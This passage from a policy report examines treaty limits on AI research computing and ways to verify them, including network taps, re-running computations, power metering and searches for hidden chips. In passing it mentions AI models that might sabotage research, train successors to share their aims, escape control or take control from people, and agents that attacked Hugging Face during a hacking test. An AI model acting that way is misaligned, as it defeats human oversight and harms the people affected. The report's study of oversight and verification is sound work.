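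These rules let a company keep earning money from its chips, whereas a cap on ownership would take the chips away. Under the strictest version, a company with one million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 of them for capabilities research. At 50% utilisation, those 50,000 would perform about 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, still enough to repeat Grok 4's training run, but the company would have to give up most of its other experiments.

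A regulator would find it hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project therefore relies on making companies publish the research they do on their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the results with every competitor. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best code out of the safety experiments, making them less relevant. The group suggests starting the allocation at 5% and raising it only once it produces safety research without much capabilities research. Even then, it assumes that a 25% allocation to published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used for them directly.

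A limit set as a share of a company's computing power also grows with the company. If that computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales have, 15% of it would match the 64% the company uses for research today in about 19 months, and 5% would do so in less than three years. Negotiators who wanted to hold research steady would have to keep lowering the share or set a fixed amount.

A low share also makes hidden chips more valuable. If the company with a million chips secretly ran another 50,000, it would add only 5% to its total computing but double its computing for capabilities research.

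Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control from people, and they would use it to set up a more durable agreement. They published quickly and have little confidence in any single detail.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

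The AI Futures Project's other main proposal restricts which models may do the research. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. A model finished on 1 January could start helping researchers on 1 October. If the company released it to the public in March, customers would have it seven months before the company's own researchers. At present, companies can use a new model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do.

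According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models, except for safety work. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of models building models from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each one.

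The waiting period limits how many times a year a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, 14 days would allow 26 generations a year, 90 days would allow four, and nine months would allow four in three years. Since training a leading model now takes much longer than two weeks, the 14-day rule can have little effect on the speed of progress today. It would start to slow progress if AI models learned to produce better ones within days. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of such rules, because people who doubt that progress will accelerate can accept them and expect to give up little.

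The nine-month rule would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. But it would not stop researchers from getting more out of an old model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. The parties would have to decide whether a nine-month-old model still counts as old if it was given more training last week. If it did, a company could keep improving the model without a new wait, but if any change restarted the wait, routine repairs would put a model out of use for months.

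An age rule doesn't specify an amount of computing power, but a company could still break it by using unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He wants companies to start by reporting how they use all their computing power and letting independent auditors check the reports.

### Pauses, taxes and conditional limits

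A complete pause would be simpler to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests one as a stopgap. Companies would have to use all their computing power for outside customers or leave it idle. They could not train new models, although they might stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

felipecalerof argues against short pauses. Preparation is most useful in what he calls a critical window, when models are close enough to being dangerous for researchers to study the danger directly. A pause that ends before then gains no time in the window. It may even lose some, because chips and algorithms go on improving while nobody uses them in a large run, and progress then jumps when the pause ends. If training efficiency triples each year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, a developer who waits six months can start a run worth about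 2.7 times the one it postponed.

Anthropic's own delay shows that a pause can be partial. Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to the notes to Amodei's essay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security.

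Instead of a pause, felipecalerof proposes several restrictions at once:

- A fixed cap on the total computation each company may spend on research in a year. Regulators could raise it over time, or for companies that had shown they could manage faster progress safely.
- A tax on research computing below that cap, with a rate that rises as a company uses more. Small companies would pay nothing.
- A cap on each training run, so that a company cannot put its whole research allowance into one very large model.

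He uses both caps and taxes because harms grow in different ways. If a danger could appear suddenly, as with a model that escapes control, a cap keeps companies below a chosen level. If harm rises gradually, as with social disruption, a tax discourages the least valuable research first and lets the rest continue. But companies would be willing to pay more as research became more profitable, so a fixed tax would slow them less each year. Companies might also split into smaller ones, each with its own cap. And a cap that only the leading companies reach would help the others catch up.

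He acknowledges that a pause could still be right, for example if danger arrives suddenly and without warning signs. A slowdown of several years might also reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress, which would leave less unused capacity at the end. The AI Futures Project argues for acting early on practical grounds, because governments that wait for the best moment may miss it or change their minds, and they would learn how to run a strict limit by running a mild one now. Its members disagree on whether strict limits would already be worthwhile today. They agree on starting once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen fall between 2027 and 2030.

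In its August 2026 report, IFP proposes conditional limits. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, improving safety, or strengthening society's defences against cyber and biological attacks. IFP does not think the evidence justifies this yet. It notes that Anthropic's tests suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August. IFP proposes no thresholds and wants CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to develop them.

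Other proposals limit what models can do rather than the computing power spent on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would not cross these limits until researchers could understand and monitor models better. He gave no number or date. A perplexity limit would account for better algorithms automatically. It would be less effective at limiting gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

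The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. The limit might be, for example, 1% a month. Unlike a cap on research computing, this would reward a company for using safer but less efficient methods. But it would also give assessors a great deal of discretion, and companies or governments could pressure them.

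### One country or several

The United States could impose any of these limits on its own companies without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, concludes that limits on research computing would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, although many people expect that China would take the lead. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Each further step in capability takes several times more computation, so a company that gives up much of its research computing falls behind by less than the size of the cut suggests.

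The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after a complete American halt. Limits imposed by one country could therefore gain about a year, whereas an agreement that included China might gain many years. An agreement would also leave both sides with many chips that they could switch back to research. A company that raised the share of its computing used for research from 5% to 64% would have 13 times as much research computing as soon as it had reassigned its chips. Its breakout time would be short, so a long-lasting limit on research might also need a limit on stockpiles.

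### The line between research and products

All the research limits require someone to decide what counts as research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and any internal inference that supports these activities. They admit they can't define research sharply. felipecalerof would count computing that a company controls if its outputs benefit the company's research. An agent that writes training examples clearly falls under that rule, but one that maintains software for both researchers and customers is harder to place.

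Work for customers can also become research. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or pay an outside firm to generate data with its model and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Two developers might still pay to use each other's models for programming. Each would record the work as serving a customer, although both models were doing AI research. A ban on buying data would not necessarily cover code or advice.

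Exemptions create a different problem. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its age rule, and Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day bar. Some exemption is hard to avoid, because researchers can't learn how a new model behaves without running it. But the new models would then run in the same kind of setting as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which were taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

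### A cap on total inference

A treaty could also cap a country's total inference, whoever performs it and for whatever purpose, but none of these authors proposes that. The AI Futures Project and IFP want more computing power to go to customers, because that leaves less for research and spreads the benefits of existing models. The nearest proposals are bans on new data centres, which would limit capacity for both inference and training. IFP and felipecalerof oppose such bans for that reason.

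The economic cost of a cap on total inference would rise quickly. If demand for inference grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's AI computing power recently did, a cap set at one year's level would block about 60% of the next year's demand. Prices would rise until enough customers dropped out, starting with those who had the least money, whether or not their use was harmful. A cap would also limit AI research by reducing the revenue that pays for it, but only slowly and indirectly.

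The best argument for restricting inference volume is that it could protect jobs, because the number of people AI replaces depends on how widely employers use it. A flat tax on every token could slow this replacement, but it would also fall on weaker models that mostly help people do their work. felipecalerof suggests a tax that rises with a model's capability, imposed only if unemployment data show that the most capable models are the ones replacing workers. Regulators would need a reliable way to rank models by capability, which does not yet exist. They also could not set the tax very high, because employers could switch to openly available models and run them on their own computers.

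## Checking how declared data centres are used

A training threshold or a cap on research computing restrains a party only if others can find out what its chips have been used for. At a declared data centre, an inspector has to do everything Baker and colleagues list except search for hidden sites. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so these checks would not cover small users.

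Suppose a declared data centre holds 20,000 H100-equivalents. Its operator may serve customers and train small models, but the treaty forbids training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. At 50% utilisation, a month's computation comes to:

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A forbidden run would take up less than 4% of that. To rule one out, the inspector can obtain records that the operator cannot change later, pick some at random, repeat the work they describe, and use meters to check that the recorded work accounts for everything the chips did.

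### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

Data centres can log which jobs ran on which chips. An article in War on the Rocks treats this kind of monitoring as the most straightforward way to verify limits on training. But an operator could edit a log before handing it over.

An inspector can use a hash to detect later edits to an operator's file. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The operator gives the inspector the hash at once and keeps the file. If the inspector asks for the file a month later, the operator has to produce one with the same hash. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that AI systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools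 it used and what it did.

A hash shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would therefore copy data directly from the data centre's cables. The working draft describes a system that two hostile states could fit to existing chips:

1. A splitter in the optical fibre copies all traffic into and out of a group of servers to a simple device called a network tap.
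2. The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only these out of the building. Both sides keep the hashes. The operator also stores the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and describes what each stretch contains.
3. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated room on its own premises.
4. Computers in the room reassemble the data, repeat the computation, compare the result with the recorded output and check whether the treaty permits the work.
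5. If everything matches, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

The operator, the inspector and a third party would each rely on their own computers in the room, and no result would leave the room unless the computers' outputs matched.

For inference, each monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The heavy traffic between chips would then stay inside the group, and the tap would mostly capture tokens, files and routine administrative traffic. A large training run connects many more chips, so the taps would have to cover either the whole cluster or a random sample of its fastest cables. Engineers at the hardware firm Amodo are still investigating whether simple splitters work reliably at those speeds.

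Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. These are design goals, since nobody has yet built the whole system.

### How many records to check

Suppose the operator carried out a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP and recorded it as ordinary inference. If every record covers the same amount of computation, about 3.9% of the month's records are false. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − 0.961^*n*, which reaches 95% after about 76 checks.

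The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the data centre itself. But the same run would be a smaller share of the work at a larger site. At a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, it would be only 0.11% of the month's work, and the inspector would need about 2,700 checks, which computers could do automatically.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that every check of a false record exposes it. Honest records must also pass. If the checking software wrongly rejected one honest record in 1,000, then 2,700 checks would produce about three false alarms. A commenter on Cankaya's draft warned that a cheating operator could hide among such alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. This problem is worse for rules that require judgement, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, than for a list of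 approved models.

False alarms matter because Cankaya's case for random checks depends on deterrence. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape every check, so the inspector can deter cheating without making it impossible, provided that the state would lose more by being caught than it hoped to gain. Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence weakens if the state can pass off a failed check as a malfunction.

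### Repeating a computation

A computer that repeats an AI computation may get a slightly different answer. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still have 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. A tiny difference can change one token in the model's output and then all the text that follows.

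Cankaya proposes recording these settings and reproducing the order of additions exactly. Only the number of requests processed together changes while a system is running, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each step. In a proof of concept, Cankaya reproduced this order in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The checking computers do not need the same type of chip as the operator's, but the software has not been optimised for speed.

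Another method, DiFR, accepts small numerical differences and tests whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the recorded text. The checker already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one. DiFR can also reveal whether an operator ran the model with less precise weights than declared. Exact repetition is stricter because it allows no unexplained numerical differences, which an operator could use to smuggle out information.

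Inspectors could check a declared training run in a similar way. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector would choose an interval, repeat the training from the saved weights on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved version. If a permitted run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP had 100 intervals, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could repeat one in just under three hours at 50% utilisation.

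But 100 intervals is a small number to sample from. If the developer falsified ten of them, the inspector would have to repeat about 25, a quarter of the run, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter intervals and a tenth were false, the inspector would need to repeat only 29, or 0.3% of the run's computation. However, the developer would have to save the weights 100 times as often.

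Exact repetition is also harder for training than for inference. One of Cankaya's critics argues that it would require developers to make every part of their software predictable and keep it predictable after each update, which would slow honest work and encourage them to use unmonitored chips. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until methods for training are ready. That may be enough for a ban on large training runs, because an inspector who can confirm that nearly all of a data centre's capacity went to inference does not need to examine any training.

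### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show mathematically that a computation took place as declared without revealing the model or the data, so the inspector would not need any computers that handle the operator's secrets. But these proofs are slow to produce. In a test that Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass needs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 at 50% utilisation could do in a tenth of a second.

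Proving only a sample of requests keeps the amount of computation manageable. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Setting aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the total, would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. These figures assume a model as small as the one in the test. Extrapolating from how the computation grew in the test, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much for a model 100 times larger.

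Current systems also prove a version of the computation that uses whole numbers, whereas AI chips round as they go. The results are close but not identical, and making a proof reproduce the rounding exactly is an unsolved problem.

### Whether the recorded work adds up

Random sampling tests the records that exist, but an operator may have left work out of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes compute accounting to find missing work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks that the register is correct, and the operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

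In 30 days, the 20,000 chips in the example provide 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the checked records account for 9 million hours of inference, 4 million of permitted training and 1 million of idle time and repairs, leaving 400,000 chip-hours unexplained. In that time, the chips could have done 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is below the limit, or 1.4 × 10^24 at full utilisation, which is above it. The operator would have needed about 70% utilisation to complete a forbidden run.

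The same uncertainty affects the declared work. An operator that ran its inference more efficiently than it admitted would have spare chip-hours, and the register would still balance. The inspector therefore needs to know the fewest chip-hours the operator could have used for the declared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating this minimum as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power the work should draw.

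Power meters can help establish how busy the chips were. A forbidden run would occupy about 770 of the 20,000 chips for the whole month. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under full load and much less when idle, so the run would add roughly half a megawatt, compared with a maximum of 14 megawatts for all the chips. A good meter can measure that difference, but the inspector must also estimate how much power the declared work should have drawn, which varies with software, temperature and customer demand.

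If the inspector's estimate of the total computation could be wrong by 5%, an illustrative figure, the error for this data centre could be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than an entire forbidden run. Such a run could go unnoticed because the accounts would still appear to balance. The table shows how accurate the estimate would have to be at data centres of different sizes, again over 30 days at 50% utilisation.

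| H100-equivalents | Total computation (FLOP) | 5% of the total (FLOP) | Error that would hide a run of 10^24 | Error that would hide a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 77% | Too large for the site |
| 20,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.9% | Too large for the site |
| 700,000 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 0.11% | 11% |

Accounting therefore suits high thresholds better than low ones. At the largest site, an inspector with a 5% error could notice a missing run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24.

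Measuring for longer helps only with random errors. If each day's estimate were off by a random 5%, the errors would partly cancel, and the total for 30 days would be off by about 0.9%, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the meter always read 5% low, or the inspector consistently misjudged the efficiency of the operator's software, averaging would not help.

Metering each group of chips separately would help more. A run concentrated on 770 chips would fill about six groups of 128, and their meters would show far too much activity for groups declared idle. The operator could instead spread the run thinly across the whole building, but the groups would then have to exchange large amounts of data, which a network tap could record.

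### Telling training from inference

Metering how busy chips were is not enough if a treaty permits one kind of work and forbids another. Workload classification uses measurements such as power consumption and memory use to infer what the chips were doing. Training tends to keep many chips working in a regular cycle, while the load from inference rises and falls with customer demand.

Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's model Claude as the inspector. From readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, Claude classified the chips' workload as training or inference and estimated the size of the model running on them. It gave a confidence level for each verdict and listed the readings it had relied on. Such a system might work well with an honest operator but fail with one that disguised training as inference.

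*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classifying workloads by their power use as difficult for this reason. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could run known jobs on the same hardware and record the power use of each. But training by reinforcement learning includes inference, so even accurate readings might not fit one category. An operator may also use its chips for other work, such as weather simulation, which inspectors have to recognise and include in their accounts of chip use.

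Restricting communication between chips could make some forms of training impractical, regardless of what the readings show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to carry the tokens of a conversation, but too slow for the updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

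Exchanging training updates requires far more bandwidth than sending out the tokens a model produces. A cluster of 128 H100s running a 400-billion-weight model at 50% utilisation produces about 80,000 tokens a second, or roughly 320 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. One full set of updates for the same model, at two bytes per weight, is 800 gigabytes. Sending it through a connection just fast enough for the tokens would take 29 days, and training a model requires thousands of such exchanges.

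Newer methods of distributed training exchange less data less often, which narrows the gap. Long prompts, images and video need a faster connection, and an operator must sometimes load a new model. The limit also does not prevent training inside a single group. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100-equivalents working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, but would need about 50 years to reach 10^26. Like accounting, this method protects a high threshold much better than a low one. According to the paper, engineers could implement it with minor changes to existing technology. They would need physical access to the site but would not need to see any code.

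### Checking how much goes to research

To check a cap on research computing, inspectors need to know what the computation was for, which no meter can measure. If the treaty limited capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing, inspectors could sample records of work in proportion to the computation each piece used, then classify the sampled work. If the true share were 15%, the estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of it with 1,000 samples, and within 0.7 points with 10,000.

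Those margins cover only random sampling error. They do not include mistakes in classifying the work, and two competent inspectors might disagree about mixed cases. Cankaya would let AI models read the records inside the isolated room, but does not specify the models or the criteria. Anthropic already uses a comparable system, Clio, to summarise how customers use Claude without showing its staff individual conversations. The company has deliberately not connected Clio to automatic enforcement.

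Cankaya considers totals such as training FLOP, or the share of computing spent on inference, too coarse for many safety rules. A list of approved models, for example, is of little use unless inspectors can identify the model that produced a particular answer. The proposed system would therefore collect enough evidence to identify every pass of data through a model. A treaty that limited only totals could be checked with less evidence.

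### Monitoring built into chips

A chip could in principle report on its own work. Many chips already support secure boot, which prevents them from starting with software that lacks an approved digital signature. Some also offer confidential computing, which protects data during a computation and lets the chip sign a statement about the code it is running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because they observe the computation most directly.

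The signature can be trusted only if the chip that produces it is secure. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could forge that chip's reports, and China has little reason to rely on security designed by an American company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, says that the confidentiality protections of current chips would probably not withstand every attack by a state. Baker and colleagues warn that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

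Cankaya advises against trying to design complex chips that rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a weakness in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts. Arms control scientists spent three decades trying to build trustworthy electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's system, the only parts that both sides must be able to inspect and trust are simple optical components such as fibre splitters.

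A device beside the chip is a compromise between the two approaches. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The UN board's brief describes simpler additions, including tamper-detecting power meters and monitors that record how chips communicate. These could report measurements remotely but could not reveal what the computation was about.

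Inspectors could also test what a server holds in memory. They would fill the memory with random numbers, then ask for a few of them at unpredictable positions and time the answers. A server that had kept something else in memory would have to fetch the missing numbers from elsewhere and answer late. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that an outside device can reliably measure that difference. Clearing a group of servers in this way would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for internal disks.

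### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine these tools with evidence from people. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if a state implemented it fully.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The parties may not trust the suppliers, and some chips may need replacing |
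| Network taps | Traffic between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Total activity, to compare with records that inspectors have re-run | Needs trusted computers and better models of each type of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know of a violation, and they may be loyal |
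| Interviews | Contradictions between what staff say | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers of checks can be much stronger than one. If three layers each missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the failures may be related. A small, loyal team that controlled a building's wiring could interfere with both the taps and the meters, and would have few colleagues who might report them.

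The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to circumvent the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. They base these conclusions on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on tests of a complete system.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not verify together. It also examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. One such claim might be that a certain building carried out no training run above 10^24 FLOP in June. The paper discusses three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based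 verification. Going by these names, oversight would include audits and interviews, proof would include cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure would include taps, meters and chip features.

Shih and colleagues describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and do not claim that the two governments could adopt a finished system now. They call for more research and testing, with officials and companies involved. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. If one country designed all the equipment, the other would have reason to suspect hidden weaknesses in it.

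### Military data centres

A government may declare a data centre but refuse to let inspectors examine the work done there because the armed forces use it. The UN board's brief lists military use, along with use in health care and finance, among the things an AI verification system could check. It does not explain how inspectors would recognise military work.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why it is hard to check how declared data centres are used. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happened. Methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

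This objection is strong against rules about what a military model may do, but weaker against limits on the amount of military computing. A power meter works the same way in a military building as in a commercial one. A treaty could require governments to declare the chips at each military site and let inspectors count them and measure their total activity, without opening any records. The inspectors would know roughly how much computing the armed forces used but not what it was for.

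If the treaty exempted military sites altogether, a government could use one for a forbidden run. A site with 20,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Exempting only isolated groups of 128 chips would lengthen the run to about six months, but armed forces might find such small groups too restrictive. According to Cankaya's draft, strong verification would matter especially if a treaty had no military exemption, since a state that cheated might then gain a strategic advantage.

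Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI. As an alternative, they point to confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by sharing information about their military AI research without accepting numerical limits.

### Pilots and remaining obstacles

Some American officials doubt that such checks can work. In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured commitments on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify", he told Fox News, quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

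Experts disagree about how long this will remain true. The UN board reported that some experts thought verification hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others thought it was impossible. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others would need large investments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors with more physical access often do not need technology that does not yet exist. For example, they could count chips and install cameras immediately if the host government let them in.

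Engineers have begun to test parts of the technology. Amodo is combining network taps with DiFR on one rack of H200 chips, and is working separately on power analysis and memory wiping. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no detection rates or costs, so it is not yet clear how well the methods work.

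A rack is also much simpler than a data centre with thousands of servers and many customers. Cankaya lists basic questions that remain open, including what traffic actually flows in and out of an AI data centre, how to install and power the taps securely, and whether a team could run undeclared work on monitored chips at a useful scale. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet established how to recognise code and data that an operator designed to pass partial re-runs while doing something else. Inspectors would also need to repeat the work on clusters secure enough for both sides to trust.

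Developers of these tools need hostile tests to find weaknesses, but publishing the results may help those who want to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could guide evaders. A joint American and Chinese programme would face this problem directly, because both governments would learn of each weakness it found in the equipment meant to monitor them.

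## Looking for undeclared chips and data centres

Power meters and network taps measure only the chips that inspectors know about. A party could obey a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP at every declared data centre while keeping another 1,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared warehouse. At 50% utilisation, those chips would finish a forbidden run in 23 days, and every check at the declared sites would still pass. A limit on use therefore requires counting chips as much as a cap on ownership does.

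*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require the host's consent. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports from chips, depend on rules about how manufacturers design the chips. The list comes from published work and informal interviews with experts, not from trials.

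A government looking for chips in its own country can demand sales records, search buildings and pay owners to come forward. These measures do little to reassure a rival country that suspects the government itself of hiding chips, so other countries need evidence they can check independently.

### Counting existing chips

The November 2025 draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require each party to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise remove it from the register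 and repair it later.

Inspectors could compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

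That figure is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is high, since a million H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP within days. One party is unlikely to hold all the missing chips, but sales records alone cannot rule it out.

Records are least useful for finding smuggled chips, because an inventory built from legal sales would show only where those chips were first sold. The draft agreement puts the number of H100s already smuggled into China at between 100,000 and one million. The lower number would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Police and intelligence agencies could watch repair shops and resellers for smuggled chips.

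### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. According to the draft agreement, probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and specialised circuits, so they would not have to track the phone chips that some of the same factories make. They would follow each AI chip through packaging, testing and sale to its installation in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

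This leaves the existing stock of chips. According to the draft, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so 20 million old chips would still matter even if sales kept growing as fast as they have and newer chips soon outweighed them.

Customs records can reveal a sudden rise in chip imports to a region whose declared data centres don't need them, and banks can flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues compare these checks with Blue Lantern, a US programme in which officials check buyers of American defence equipment before and after delivery. Such records miss chips a country makes for itself, and shell companies can conceal the real buyer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that chip-based monitoring depends on manufacturing staying concentrated, and that the period in which this holds is getting shorter.

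### Visits and location checks

Inspectors need to know where a site is before they can visit it, but once there they can count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They can also confirm a suspicion that a building is an undeclared data centre, because server racks and cooling equipment are obvious from inside.

A chip could also report roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, and the chip returns an answer signed with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Requests from several servers narrow the area further. This method reveals less about the owner than a visit does, but it may not distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse in the next town.

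MIRI's *Summary* of the verification report warns that these answers, like a chip's other signed reports, are only as trustworthy as the chip's secret key. Today's chips would also need new firmware, which owners could refuse to install. The draft agreement cites an estimate of two to five years to develop secure mechanisms for monitoring chips remotely. It expresses hope that engineers could then fit them to existing chips in one or two more years, provided inspectors had already found the chips. Location checks can therefore show that a known chip has moved or stopped responding, but they cannot find one that was never registered.

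### Satellites and electricity

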